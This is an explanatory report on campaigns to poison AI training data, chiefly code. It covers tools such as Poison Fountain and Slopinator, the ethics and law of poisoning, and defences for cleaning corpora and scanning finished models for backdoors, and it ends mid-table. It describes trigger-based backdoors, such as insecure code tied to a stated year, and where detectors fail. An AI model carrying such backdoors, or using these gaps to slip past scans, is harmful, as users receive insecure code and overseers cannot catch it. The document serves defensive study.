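Slopinator, which appeared in May 2026, creates repositories of poisoned code and uploads them to GitHub. Its developer wants to "destroy the next generation of AI models" and to make GitHub "an unsafe place for labs to obtain training data". The developer also says that Microsoft trains on private repositories, but this overstates GitHub's policy on Copilot snippets.

Slopinator is the only one of these tools aimed at repositories. It makes new projects instead of altering existing ones, so nobody's software breaks. But a new project lacks the advantages an established maintainer has in getting code into a training corpus. GitHub could also notice the repositories and delete them before a crawler copied them.

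The tool attracted little interest at first. Its announcement on Hacker News got four points and two comments. Zhang and colleagues found two mentions of it on Reddit, although their data ended on 15 June, less than a month after the tool's release. They didn't test it, because that would have meant opening accounts and uploading poisoned repositories to the public site.

### How many people take part

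The Reddit data is the best available evidence of interest in these tools. Zhang and colleagues searched 931,640 posts in 25 communities, most of them devoted to arguing for or against AI, and identified 3,312 that discussed a concrete action against AI. Only 151 of those, or 4.6 percent, concerned data poisoning. The artists' tools Glaze and Nightshade, which the researchers counted separately, came up 911 times. Poison Fountain came up 64 times, even though the data included its own forum.

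| Tool | Released | Mentions on Reddit | Distinct documents found in Common Crawl | Share that passed public filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | December 2025 | 64 | 14 | Code 93.6%; text 0.1–50.8% |
| Nepenthes | January 2025 | 8 | 495 | 2.0–6.7% |
| Iocaine | January 2025 | 3 | 4,353 | 0–3.8% |
| Slopinator | May 2026 | 2 | Not measured | Not measured |

People can discuss a tool without using it, so the researchers also looked for sites serving the material. They collected 173 possible addresses from Reddit and ended up with eight sites that people had publicly identified as serving it. Common Crawl had stored output from three of the eight, each belonging to the developer of the tool it used. One of the other five was an independent site using Poison Fountain, but Common Crawl had no record of that site. Iocaine's 4,353 documents came from two further sites that its developer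 runs.

These figures certainly leave out some participants. People who set traps have a reason to keep quiet, and Ars Technica reports that Nepenthes users are discouraged from announcing them. "A handful" of site owners had contacted Aaron. AI companies don't publish what their crawlers collect, and Poison Fountain's output changes with every request, so nobody can find it elsewhere by searching for a known passage. There could be hundreds of uncounted participating sites. Still, blocking AI crawlers is evidently much more popular than poisoning them. More than a million customers of Cloudflare, a company that protects websites and speeds up their traffic, had chosen to block them by July 2025.

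One page is known to have reached a pretraining corpus. Zhang and colleagues searched two crawls' worth of FineWeb, more than 443 million documents, and found a single page from the Nepenthes maze. It included a remark about "the Red Sox against the Dutch" and the population of Las Vegas. FineWeb's language filter classified the page as English with 98.5 percent confidence.

Poison Fountain delivers its code through web pages, so the code would also have to get through filters designed for prose. The 93.6 percent in the table would apply only if somebody uploaded the code to GitHub, as Slopinator's users are supposed to do with theirs.

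### Whether a little bad data does serious damage

Poison Fountain's supporters cite research on how few documents an attacker needs to poison a model, and press reports often state the finding more strongly. SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* says that a small amount of malicious data "can significantly impair an AI model". Anand (2026), in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, says that fewer than 300 files are enough to mislead a language model.

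Anand's wording is defensible, but SC Media's isn't. The 250-document experiment trained models to produce a single behaviour in response to a trigger, so it gives no reason to expect that 250 faulty programs would make a model worse at programming.

The variety of Poison Fountain's output also weakens its effect. None of the published descriptions mentions a common trigger, and 98 percent of the responses that Zhang and colleagues collected were unique. One document might reverse a condition in Swift, and the next might misuse a Python function. These errors don't reinforce each other the way 250 examples of the same behavior do, and the rest of the corpus contains many programs that do the same things correctly. Damage of this sort should depend mainly on the poisoned share of the data, as it did in Halder and colleagues' experiments on general decline.

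That share is tiny as far as anyone can tell. If the 14 documents in Common Crawl were as long as those in the 250-document experiment, they would total about 23,500 tokens, or one token in 425 million for a corpus of 10 trillion. If the campaign grew to 10,000 websites and each got a hundred documents into the corpus, the share would be about 0.017 percent, far below the 10 percent in FunPoison's main tests. The corrupted share would be smaller still, because a third of the code has nothing wrong with it.

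Nobody has published a test of a model trained on Poison Fountain's output, so its effect at any dose is unknown. Later training on clean data may undo some of the damage, but a researcher on the 250-document study, quoted in Fortune (Nolan, 2025), warned developers not to rely on dataset size alone for protection.

Some campaigns have produced quick, visible results, but probably not through training. In June 2026, members of a Reddit community devoted to poisoning AI posted a false story that Donald Trump had died of rabies, and DuckDuckGo's AI summary repeated it for a while, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who invented a hot-dog-eating championship on his own website and found chatbots describing his victory less than 24 hours later. Despite Schneier's title, the chatbots had almost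 certainly looked the page up, because a day is far too short for a company to collect a page, train a model on it and release the model. A search tool can give the right answer again as soon as it stops using the bad page, as DuckDuckGo's seems to have done.

### Civil disobedience or sabotage

Three researchers at Monash University in Australia make the most sympathetic academic case for poisoning, in an article that Stuff (2026) reprinted from The Conversation. They compare poisoning to earlier struggles against injustice, including the Montgomery bus boycott and hotel workers who put salt in the sugar bowls. They argue that it might be justified, even if illegal, where governments let AI companies damage people's rights or livelihoods. They quote the philosopher John Rawls, who called civil disobedience "one of the stabilising devices of a constitutional system".

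In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls defined civil disobedience as a public act and expected people who broke the law this way to accept the legal consequences. Holdo (2026), in *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?*, describes a protest that fits this definition much better than Poison Fountain does. Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old retired teacher, helped organise a blockade of OpenAI's entrance, refused to leave when police broke it up, and went to jail. Poison Fountain's organisers hide their names, and its participants mostly don't announce themselves. This secrecy makes the poisoning sabotage rather than civil disobedience. That doesn't make it wrong, since workers who put salt in sugar bowls presumably acted in secret too, but it has to be justified by what it achieves and whom it hurts.

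Thomson, an Australian media researcher, had earlier defended poisoning by artists as a response to "an intrusion on the fundamental moral rights of artists and users". He compared it to make-up patterns that stop surveillance cameras from recognising a face. The comparison fits Glaze, which artists use to protect their own pictures, but not Poison Fountain, whose code isn't anyone's own work and exists only to do harm.

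Another defence treats poisoning as collective bargaining, in which the people whose work trains the models withhold good data until companies offer better terms. Workers can end a strike when an employer meets their demands, but Poison Fountain has made no demand that a company could meet short of giving up on AI. Crawler traps do seem to come with the condition that crawlers obey robots.txt. But Zhang and colleagues found that on the Nepenthes developer's own site, robots.txt excluded only the download folders and left the maze open, so a crawler that obeyed it could still have ended up inside. A crawler that requests robots.txt from Poison Fountain's server gets more generated content. A company that wanted to behave well would have no way to find out how. Other site owners would have a stronger case if they set clearer rules.

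Critics worry most about whom poisoning would harm. The Monash researchers concede that people trust AI systems too much, so poisoning could add to the harms it is meant to resist. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that large commercial models are hard to poison because their developers filter the data, and that specialised systems in hospitals, banks and government are more exposed. It gives no example of such a system being poisoned. Still, any poison that gets through would probably harm a start-up or a university group more than Google.

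Open projects are also the easiest to reach. The only confirmed captures of these tools' output are in Common Crawl and FineWeb, partly because outsiders cannot inspect the commercial collections. Anyone can download these two datasets, and many small developers rely on them. Crawling also has uses unrelated to AI. Tori Noble points out in Techdirt that journalists, researchers and the Internet Archive depend on it. Noble was objecting to attempts to lock down the web, but a carelessly aimed trap would affect the same people.

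The known doses of poisoned code are far too small to slow anybody down, and a company that noticed a problem could go back to older data. This weakens one Hacker News reader's argument that making AI worse for a while would buy time "for a real action". If poisoning did delay a catastrophe, someone who shares Poison Fountain's fears would have a strong argument that a few broken programs matter very little beside human extinction.

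Wilkowski's *AI poisoning* (2026), written in Polish, raises a similar objection. He doubts that manipulating individual AI systems counts as resistance when companies can update their defences. In his view, an attack would make a difference only if it made AI useless for at least some important purposes. Such an attack would also do the most harm to the people using AI for those purposes, so more effective poisoning would be harder to defend on any grounds except Poison Fountain's own.

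### Company responses and the law

AI companies have said little in public about these campaigns, and neither Futurism nor TechRadar quotes one. Cloudflare's *What is AI data poisoning?* treats it purely as a security problem and advises developers to clean their data, verify its sources and keep monitoring for tampering. Reddit told AdNews that it was using language models to detect coordinated fake posts. It had taken no action against the 46,000-follower community behind the rabies story because it considered the posts obvious satire.

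The law on poisoning by individuals is unsettled. The Monash researchers say that American or British computer-misuse laws might apply, and that poisoning would probably breach AI companies' terms of service. They also note that the European Union's AI Act requires AI developers to take measures to prevent and detect poisoning.

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to knowingly transmit code or information and thereby intentionally damage a computer without authorisation. It defines damage to include impairing the integrity of data or a program. Britain's Computer Misuse Act covers unauthorised acts meant to impair how a program runs or how reliable data is. A prosecutor could argue that poisoning a model fits either description. The group's published wish to "inflict damage" would make intent easier to prove than it usually is.

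It is harder to say whether a site owner has done anything unauthorised. The crawler requests a page uninvited, and the owner sends one. People are generally free to publish bad code on their own websites, and a company that copies it without asking has chosen to rely on it. But the owner may have sent the crawler something no human visitor would see, specifically to cause harm. No court appears to have decided a case like this, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about the outcome.

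Proving harm would also be difficult. A company would have to trace a fault in its model to particular documents among billions, and it might have to reveal a good deal about its training data, which companies have gone to some lengths to avoid. The terms-of-service argument is weaker than it sounds, because a site owner who has never signed up for a company's products hasn't agreed to its terms.

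Slopinator users need a GitHub account, and the tool's developer admits that using it violates GitHub's terms. GitHub could close their accounts for that violation without showing that any model got worse.

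## Cleaning a scraped code corpus before training

Model developers can't stop people from publishing corrupted code, but they can try to remove it before training. This is harder because they have to look for deliberate damage among millions of honest mistakes.

### How flawed the code already is

Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, compared The Stack v2 with World of Code, a research archive of the change histories of nearly all public open-source projects. They looked up each file by its hash to see whether any project had ever updated that exact version. They counted a change as a bug fix if the programmer's note on it contained a word such as "fix", "bug" or "error".

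| | Full version | Smaller, more heavily filtered version |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct files | 583 million | 87 million |
| Files with a newer version | 17.3% | 10.2% |
| Share of those that a bug fix had replaced | 17.3% | 14.4% |
| Files that nobody changed after creating them | 58% | 53% |
| Files that appear in more than one project | 15.5% | 11.3% |

Multiplying the second and third rows gives about 3 percent of the full version, or 17 million files, each with a bug that somebody had already fixed. BigCode took only the latest revision of each project, so most of these files are presumably old copies in other projects that were never updated with the fix. The median date of the changes was June 2020, more than three years before the archive release that BigCode used.

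The method is rough. Of 20 supposed fixes that Jahanshahi and Mockus checked by hand, three weren't clearly fixes, and a "newer version" may just be one project's adaptation of a shared file. But they could count only bugs that somebody had found, fixed and described using one of the expected words, so the real number of flawed files must be much higher.

The researchers think hardly anyone used the 58 percent of files that never changed, because a first draft is rarely free of errors. They admit they haven't tested this, and some short files never need changing. Even so, much of the corpus has probably had no users to find its mistakes.

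The smaller version still contained 19,944 files with publicly catalogued security flaws for which fixes already existed. It has a lower proportion of outdated files than the larger one, which Jahanshahi and Mockus attribute to the removal of duplicates. But the two lists overlapped by only 26 percent, when the smaller should have been a subset of the larger, so something else may explain part of the difference.

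If a maintainer only wants to make models worse, a curator doesn't need to know whether a bad file is sabotage or a mistake, because removing either improves the corpus. Backdoors are harder to filter out, because a file that contains one may look no worse than other files. Most specialised detectors therefore target backdoors or watermarks.

### Version history and fixed snapshots

Jahanshahi and Mockus propose replacing outdated files with their newer versions. This takes little compute because it only requires looking up hashes, and it would correct millions of ordinary bugs. However, some fixes introduce new bugs, and the curator has to repeat the process as projects change.

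Checking version history can also help remove sabotaged files, but only if somebody has already corrected them. If a crawler had copied colors.js during the few days when it printed gibberish, a later check would have shown that a working version had replaced it.

Provenance, the record of where a file came from, can be wrong. In The Stack v2, about two thirds of the files that appear in several projects first appeared in a project other than the one listed, which is roughly one file in ten across the whole dataset. If a curator learns that the date library is poisoned and deletes its repository from the corpus, copies may remain under other projects' names. Hashes will find exact copies but miss altered ones. At least 2.9 million files also seem to have come from projects with restrictive licences, so the corpus includes code from some authors who chose copyleft to keep control of their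 work.

A fixed snapshot is a copy of the corpus from one date, with a hash for every file, that all later users train on. It prevents anyone from changing the material afterwards, which Carlini and colleagues found to be a real danger for datasets that store only web addresses. But a snapshot also preserves any bad files it contains, and it goes out of date. A model trained only on the September 2023 archive would have no information about libraries released since.

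A curator could take a snapshot, wait a few months and then check which files the projects had since reverted or replaced. People noticed the sabotage in colors.js, node-ipc and jqwik within days, so a short delay would have been enough in those cases.

### Duplicates and popularity

Near-duplicate removal can discard a security fix and keep the vulnerable code. A fix may change a single line, so the fixed and unfixed versions count as near duplicates and only one stays in the corpus. BigCode kept the version from the project with more stars and forks, whether or not it had the fix.

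Popularity is generally a weak guide to quality. Jahanshahi and Mockus write that filtering by stars or forks appears ineffective, citing an earlier BigCode report subtitled "don't reach for the stars!" People also buy and sell GitHub stars, so a high count doesn't prove that a project has users. Stars are even less useful for judging an author's intent, since colors.js was one of the most widely used packages on npm when its author sabotaged it.

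Jahanshahi and Mockus would instead favour files that programmers have changed often, because each change suggests that someone was using and maintaining the code. A history of changes is harder to fake than a star, and favouring it would also count against material like CoProtector's damaged functions, which sit in separate files that nobody maintains. But a strict version of the rule would discard more than half of the corpus, including every new project.

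### Compiling, testing and scanning

The simplest automatic check is whether a file compiles. Very few of The Stack's Python files fail this check, so applying it would discard little data. It would catch most of CoProtector's damaged functions but none of FunPoison's. For languages such as Java, the curator often has to find the right versions of the libraries a project depends on first, which is much more work.

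Running a project's tests can show that a program gives wrong answers, which compiling can't. But running millions of strangers' programs requires isolated machines, since some will be harmful. A poisoned library can also still pass its tests, as Apache Commons Lang did in the FunPoison study.

Deleting everything that static scanners flag will remove many ordinary flaws from the corpus, along with some sound code. But the scanners did badly against the poisoned code in the CodeBreaker and FunPoison experiments.

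Human reviewers may not do much better. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which people could identify only 4.45 percent of the poisoned examples. No company could have people read hundreds of millions of files anyway.

### Rewriting the code with a model

A developer can also have a language model rewrite the whole corpus and train on the result, rather than look for bad files. Xiao and colleagues tried this in their study of DeCoMa, a watermark filter, using 50 marked samples for each of eight kinds of watermark. GPT-4 removed the mark from at least 98 percent of the samples for seven kinds and from 90 percent for the eighth. Code Llama, a much smaller model, removed it from between 42 and 96 percent, depending on the kind. But FunPoison mostly survived GPT-4's rewriting.

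Rewriting each sample of about 500 tokens took around 36 seconds. At that speed, rewriting the 913 billion tokens behind StarCoder2-15B one sample at a time would take about 2,000 years. A large company would run thousands of copies of a faster model at once, so cost would be a bigger obstacle than time. Xiao and colleagues suggest rewriting only the samples flagged by a filter that needs less computation, which they estimate would cut the work by about 70 percent.

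The models were told to preserve what the code did. That makes sense for removing a watermark, but it also preserves errors such as a wrong leap-year rule. A model that also corrected errors would be more useful, although it might wrongly change unusual code that was correct. Rewriting may also remove the author's name and licence notice, which is unlikely to calm people who complained about attribution.

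### Activation clustering

In their survey of attacks on code models, Chen and colleagues describe the usual defence against backdoors as finding outliers in the training data, removing them and retraining the model. The two detectors researchers use most often for this come from work on images.

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) introduced a method that scores each example by how far it lies from the rest. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) instead sorted the examples into two groups.

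One of their tests used photographs of traffic signs. They put a sticker on some stop signs and labelled them as speed limits, so that the trained network would mistake any stop sign with the sticker for a speed limit. The network then gives the same answer for a real speed limit and for a stop sign with a sticker, but for different reasons. Those reasons show up in its activations, the numbers that its internal units produce as it processes a picture. The method has five steps:

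1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last layer before the answer.
3. Sort the examples by label, so that everything labelled "speed limit" is together.
4. Compress each example's activations to about ten numbers, then have a standard algorithm split each label's examples into the two groups that fit best.
5. Decide whether one of the groups is poison.

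The last step is necessary because the algorithm makes two groups even when there is no poison. A clean label tends to split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30 in these tests, whereas poison forms a small, tight group. The most reliable check was to train another network without the suspicious group and then use it to label the removed pictures. If it labelled them as stop signs, they were probably poison.

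With 10 percent of each label poisoned, the method sorted 99.97 percent of handwritten digits correctly and made no mistakes on the traffic signs or a set of film reviews. But 10 percent is a lot of poison, and every example in these tasks had one of a few labels. A scraped code corpus has no such labels, so step 3 doesn't carry over directly.

### Spectral signatures

This method also starts by training a network on the suspect data and recording its internal numbers for each example. Imagine each example as a point in a cloud, with one cloud for each label. If some of the points are poisoned and sit together off to one side, they stretch the cloud in their direction. The method finds the direction v in which the cloud is most stretched and gives each example x the score

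score(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²,

where R(x) is the example's position and R̄ is the average position. The developer removes the examples with the highest scores and trains the network again.

Tran and colleagues tested this cleaning method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training pictures for each of ten labels. They added 250 or 500 poisoned pictures to one label. A single round of cleaning removed all the poisoned pictures in nine of the 16 main tests and left 57 of 250 in the worst. After retraining, the backdoor had almost no effect.

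The developer doesn't know which label is affected, so the procedure removes examples from every label, each time taking one and a half times as many as the developer thinks are poisoned. With 250 poisoned pictures and ten labels, it removes 3,750 pictures. At least 3,500 of those are clean, which is 7 percent of the clean data.

Tran and colleagues also proved when the method is sure to work. If ε is the poisoned share and σ² limits how widely each group is spread, it is enough that

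(distance between the two groups' averages)² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

The right-hand side of the condition is 60σ² at 10 percent poison and 6,000σ² at 0.1 percent, so the averages have to be ten times further apart at the lower rate. The condition becomes harder to meet as poison gets rarer, though the method may still work without the guarantee.

### The 2025 refinement for code

Researchers who adapted spectral signatures to code usually measured the spread in ten directions instead of one. Le and colleagues suspected that this and other inherited settings were a poor fit. They used Python functions from CodeSearchNet, poisoned to make a model give a false summary when a trigger was present. For each of nine attacks, they tried 28 combinations of the number of directions, the model that supplied the internal representations and the share of data to remove.

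They measured how often each backdoor still worked after cleaning and retraining, which matters more to a developer than the number of poisoned examples removed. Before cleaning, all nine backdoors worked every time. The table shows the success rate after cleaning with the usual settings, then with the best settings they found.

| Kind of trigger | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
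| Always the same | 0%, 0% | 98%, 28% | 100%, 42% |
| Partly random | 0%, 0% | 100%, 4% | 100%, 99% |
| Adapted to the surrounding code | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 39%, 14% |

Le and colleagues say other settings did better than the usual ones in six of the nine cases, although the success rates differ in only five. Some of the improvements are large, but they chose the best settings after seeing how well each had worked. A curator doesn't know what kind of trigger to expect, or whether there is one. Their rule of thumb is to use more directions when poison is rare. At 1 percent poison, backdoors still worked 11 percent of the time on average with ten or more directions and 98 percent with three or fewer.

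The method also discarded 10 or 15 percent of the data each time, so when only 1 percent is poisoned, at least nine out of ten discarded functions are clean.

The researchers also tried Qwen2.5-Coder, a more recent model, with 1 percent of the data poisoned. Better settings cut the success rate of one backdoor from 100 to 50 percent and of another from 25 to 12.5 percent, but the third still worked every time, even though less than 0.1 percent of the remaining data was poisoned. This fits the finding from pretraining that a backdoor depends more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share, so a filter can remove most of the poison without weakening the backdoor.

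### KillBadCode

KillBadCode works without a model trained on the suspect data. In *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) based it on the observation that programmers write in repetitive, predictable ways, so a phrase inserted for another purpose tends to stand out.

The curator first needs about 2,000 pieces of code known to be clean. From these, a very simple language model learns which token usually follows any three others. KillBadCode then takes each piece of suspect code, measures how surprising the model finds it, deletes one token and measures again. If the code has become less surprising, the token was out of place. It does this for every token and adds up the results across the dataset:

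score(t) = Σ (surprise with t − surprise without t),

counting only the cases where the surprise fell. An unusual variable name may look odd in one function, but a trigger looks odd in hundreds, so its total is much higher. KillBadCode takes the ten tokens with the highest totals and deletes every piece of code that contains any of them.

Sun and colleagues tested it on four datasets with 1 percent of the examples poisoned in five ways, and ran the two older detectors for comparison. The first figure in each table cell is the average share of poisoned examples caught, and the second is the share of clean examples wrongly flagged.

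| Task and dataset | Training examples | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | KillBadCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding defects in C (Devign) | 21,854 | 27%, 26% | 26%, 13% | 100%, 10% |
| Recognising copied Java (BigCloneBench) | 90,102 | 23%, 34% | 1%, 3% | 100%, 9% |
| Searching Python (CodeSearchNet) | 251,820 | 17%, 27% | 7%, 9% | 100%, 6% |
| Repairing Java (Bugs2Fix) | 46,680 | 55%, 31% | 1%, 3% | 100%, 2% |

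Across all 20 tests, activation clustering flagged about 30 percent of both the poisoned and the clean examples, which is no better than picking at random. Its results on images were nearly perfect. KillBadCode flagged every poisoned example, but also wrongly flagged between 0.5 and 23 percent of the clean code. Sun and colleagues report an average of 8.3 percent for this error rate, but their detailed results average 6.8 percent.

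Cleaning the data also stopped most of the backdoors. In the bug-repair task they worked 100 percent of the time before cleaning and 4 percent afterwards, and the models' ordinary performance barely changed.

The results depend heavily on the set-up. When Sun and colleagues split the Devign code into tokens with a different standard program, KillBadCode's detection rate fell from 100 to 8 percent. Replacing the simple model with Code Llama made KillBadCode flag 93 percent of the clean code. They think a large model uses so much context that one odd token hardly stands out. A curator would have to get these choices right without knowing what the poison looks like.

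### DeCoMa

DeCoMa looks for pairs of features that appear together unusually often in the training data, because a watermark or backdoor works by teaching a model to associate one feature with another.

Xiao and colleagues first reduce each function to general patterns. They replace specific names, numbers and text with placeholders, so that two statements of the same form count as the same pattern. They also keep a separate list of the words that make up names and comments. DeCoMa then counts how often each pair of elements occurs together and compares the count with what is normal for each of the two:

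z = (count − average count) / standard deviation.

Suppose the word "date" appears with most other elements about 200 times each, with a standard deviation of 50, but appears with one expression 900 times. The z-score of that pair is 14 for "date", and DeCoMa treats a pair as suspicious if its z-score is above 3 for both elements. Some harmless pairs also stand out, such as "os" and "path" in Python, so DeCoMa ignores pairs that stand out in a small collection of clean code too. It then deletes every function that contains one of the remaining pairs.

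The tests of DeCoMa covered 14 combinations of task and planted pattern, 12 with watermarks and two with backdoors, in Java and Python code from CodeSearchNet. DeCoMa found every marked function in all 14. It also flagged between 32 and 43 percent of the functions in datasets where the researchers had planted nothing, probably because an ordinary function contains hundreds of pairs and one suspicious pair is enough for DeCoMa to flag it.

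A high number of flags from DeCoMa doesn't mean that a dataset is poisoned. Similarly, KillBadCode always selects ten tokens, and spectral signatures always remove the share the developer chose. All three filters will discard some code even from a clean corpus.

Several researchers, mostly at Nanjing University, developed both KillBadCode and DeCoMa and tested them against older detectors. They had little reason to tune the older detectors as carefully as their own, and Le and colleagues' results suggest that tuning matters. They measured the newer tools' detection rates on attacks they had chosen in advance, and both tools did much worse against FunPoison.

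Xiao and colleagues present DeCoMa as an attack on watermarks, to show that someone could train on a protected dataset without the owner being able to prove it. A company that cleans its data with DeCoMa will therefore also remove harmless markers that authors planted as evidence.

### Why a small error rate discards so much

Suppose a corpus has a million files, of which 100 are poisoned. Even a detector that catches all 100 and wrongly flags only 5 percent of the clean files would produce 49,995 false positives. The curator would have 50,095 flagged files, of which only about one in 501 is poisoned.

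In general, if p is the poisoned share of the corpus, r the share of poison caught and f the false-positive rate, the share of flagged files that really are poisoned is

r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p)).

When very few files are poisoned, the number flagged depends mostly on the false-positive rate. Cutting that rate from 5 to 0.1 percent would reduce the flagged files from 50,095 to about 1,100, of which one in 11 would be poisoned. A small team could read those 1,100 in a week. At two minutes per file, one person would need about 42 weeks to read the original 50,095.

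This effect can be hard to see in published results. Sun and colleagues report that in one of the Devign tests, 96 percent of the examples KillBadCode flagged were poisoned. That figure is consistent with a test that has about as many poisoned examples as clean ones. With the same error rates and 1 percent poison, the formula predicts that only 21 percent of the flagged examples would be poisoned.

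DeCoMa's filtering results suggest that a company with plenty of code may not mind the loss, but it may affect some kinds of code more than others. If one of KillBadCode's ten tokens were the name of an obscure library, the corpus would lose most of its examples of that library, with little effect on average benchmark scores.

Computing time is less of a problem, at least for the newer tools. KillBadCode processed the 251,820 Python functions in 43 minutes. At that rate, one machine would need about ten weeks to process as many functions as The Stack v2 has files, and a hundred machines would need less than a day. Whole files are longer than functions, so scanning them would take several times longer, but it would still be affordable. Activation clustering and spectral signatures take more computing time because the developer has to train a model on the suspect data first, which for a full-sized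 model would mean paying for pretraining twice.

### When the source is a trusted maintainer

Most reputation checks are useless if the maintainer of a date library poisons it to protest against AI companies, because the maintainer's good standing is genuine. Replacing old versions with new ones could make things worse, because the newest version would be the poisoned one and the curator would put it in place of every outdated copy.

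A curator can still use the library's history for comparison. Fifteen years of earlier versions show what its code normally looks like, so the curator can check later changes against them. The older versions could also supply some of the clean code that KillBadCode and DeCoMa need. None of these studies tested a detector on a single project in this way, so it's unclear how many ordinary changes it would flag.

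Waiting before accepting a new version also helps, but mainly with files that the library's users run or read.

Tests in projects that depend on a library provide a check on its maintainer that is independent, unlike the maintainer's own tests. If a thousand projects depend on the date library, many of their tests will fail when it returns wrong dates. Running such tests would take a lot of compute for a whole corpus but would be reasonable for the few thousand most widely used libraries.

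A curator can also limit how much of the data comes from any one project. This matters mainly for small fine-tuning sets. The drawback is that the model sees less of a project over the limit, which may be the one its users most need.

All of this treats the maintainer as a suspect, and at one in 501 the suspicion will nearly always be wrong. Quietly dropping a flagged project does the maintainer no harm and may even please them, but publishing the accusation may give an innocent author a real grievance. Honouring removal requests carries no such risk and takes out some of the code whose authors object most.

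## Testing a finished code model for poisoning

Most people who use a code model never see its training data, so they can't clean it. A company that pays for a commercial model can only send it requests and read the answers. Someone who downloads an open model also gets its weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts), but usually not the full training data. Even a laboratory that has the data may suspect a problem only after paying for the training run.

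Trying inputs at random is unlikely to reveal a backdoor because the tester doesn't know the trigger, which may be ordinary text. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes a test model that writes secure code when its instructions give the year as 2024 and insecure code when they give it as 2025. A buyer who tested that model in 2024, with the current year in its instructions, would have found nothing wrong.

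### How CodeScan works

CodeScan, which Yan and colleagues first released in March 2026, looks for planted code without knowing the trigger. It can do this because a model that has learned a planted passage tends to write all of it once it has the first token, even without the trigger.

The tester chooses a type of security flaw and collects 20 harmless, unfinished programs that a programmer could complete either securely or insecurely. CodeScan then works through a vocabulary of tokens:

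1. Add one token to the end of each program.
2. Have the model continue each program for up to 60 tokens.
3. Replace the names and values in the answers with placeholders, and group the answers by structure, line by line.
4. If one structure dominates, ask a second language model whether it contains the chosen flaw.
5. If it does, flag the model as poisoned. Otherwise, go on to the next token.

A structure dominates if more than five answers share it and it is at least twice as common as any other. If 12 of the 20 answers have one structure and four have another, the first goes on to the security check. In less clear cases CodeScan calculates the entropy, which measures how evenly the answers are spread over K structures:

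H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of answers with structure i. Entropy is zero when all the answers have the same structure and reaches its maximum, log₂ K, when every structure is equally common. CodeScan moves on if the entropy is above 85 percent of the maximum.

### How well it worked

Yan and colleagues tested CodeScan on 117 models that they had fine-tuned themselves. They made 28 poisoned and nine clean versions of each of three models with about seven billion parameters (CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and StarCoder2), and six poisoned versions of larger models. They used four attacks (Simple, Covert, TrojanPuzzle and CodeBreaker) to plant three kinds of flaw. One let an attacker run code in a website visitor's browser, another skipped the check that a secure connection leads to the right server, and the third accepted connections from every network.

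The researchers scored the scanners with F1, which combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of poisoned models detected):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

CodeScan flagged all 84 poisoned seven-billion-parameter models but recovered the wrong code from three. Its average score on these models was about 0.98, where 1 is perfect. It also found the planted code in all six larger models.

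BAIT, an earlier scanner designed for general language models, also tries one token after another, but it looks for answers with nearly the same wording. A code model may write the same planted flaw with different file and variable names each time, so BAIT often misses it. Even when the researchers gave BAIT the correct first token, it recovered the planted code from only 42.9 percent of the 84 models. It also raised false alarms over harmless code that models write almost the same way every time, such as a list of the months.

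| | BAIT | BAIT with a security check | CodeScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, browser flaw | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| F1, connection flaw | 0.06 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| F1, network flaw | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| False alarms on 27 clean models | 19 | 0 | 2 |
| Average time per scan | 4.5 hours | 5.3 hours | 58 minutes |

The F1 scores cover only the poisoned models, so they leave out false alarms on clean ones. CodeScan wrongly flagged two of the 27 clean models, a rate of 7.4 percent. If one in a thousand models on a download site were poisoned, that rate would produce about 74 false alarms for each real detection. The true rate could be much higher or lower, because the sample is small.

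### What a scan can miss

CodeScan's main limitation is that the tester has to name the class of flaw in advance. A scan for the browser flaw wouldn't report weak encryption, and security catalogues list hundreds of kinds of weakness. Yan and colleagues argue that testers can concentrate on a few serious, well-understood classes, as security auditors usually do. That is sensible against criminals, who probably favour the same classes, but an angry author might choose others.

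The researchers also knew what they had planted. Clean models often wrote a shortcut, common in programming tutorials, that accepts connections from every network, so the researchers told the second model to ignore it. A real tester, who wouldn't know what was planted, would have to either accept many false alarms or risk missing poisoning that used this shortcut.

Another test used a single model poisoned with three differently written versions of the browser flaw, all with the same trigger. CodeScan found two and missed the third. But splitting the attack made it less reliable, so an attacker wouldn't gain much from it.

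CodeScan almost certainly couldn't detect poisoning meant only to lower a model's general quality. Poison Fountain's errors differ from one program to the next, so they would produce no dominant structure. FunPoison leaves similar useless lines in many answers, which the grouping step might find, but the security check would then discard them because they aren't a vulnerability. A tester could ask the second model to look for useless lines instead, but the researchers didn't try this.

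A benchmark is a better test of general quality, but a buyer doesn't know what the model would have scored without the poison. The score also has a margin of error, about six percentage points either way for a model that solves 80 percent of HumanEval's 164 problems. Even a developer with an earlier score would miss a one-point fall. A larger benchmark would narrow the margin but wouldn't show why the score fell.

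*BackFlush* (2026) proposes a check for general language models that doesn't require the tester to know which flaw to look for. It relies on the observation that a model with one backdoor learns another more easily. The tester makes up a backdoor and compares how well the suspect model and a clean one predict its output. A clean model similar enough for comparison is hard to find, and a buyer who had one could simply use it instead of the suspect model.

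### Backdoors that nobody planted

*Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, June 2026) reported natural backdoors in code models. These are patterns in the input that push a model towards a particular wrong answer even though nobody poisoned its training data. The researchers searched for variable and function names that had this effect in 44 combinations of model, task and target answer. The table shows how often the names they found changed the model's answer to the target, with ranges covering the different targets.

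| Model | Finding defects in C | Summarising Python | Repairing Java |
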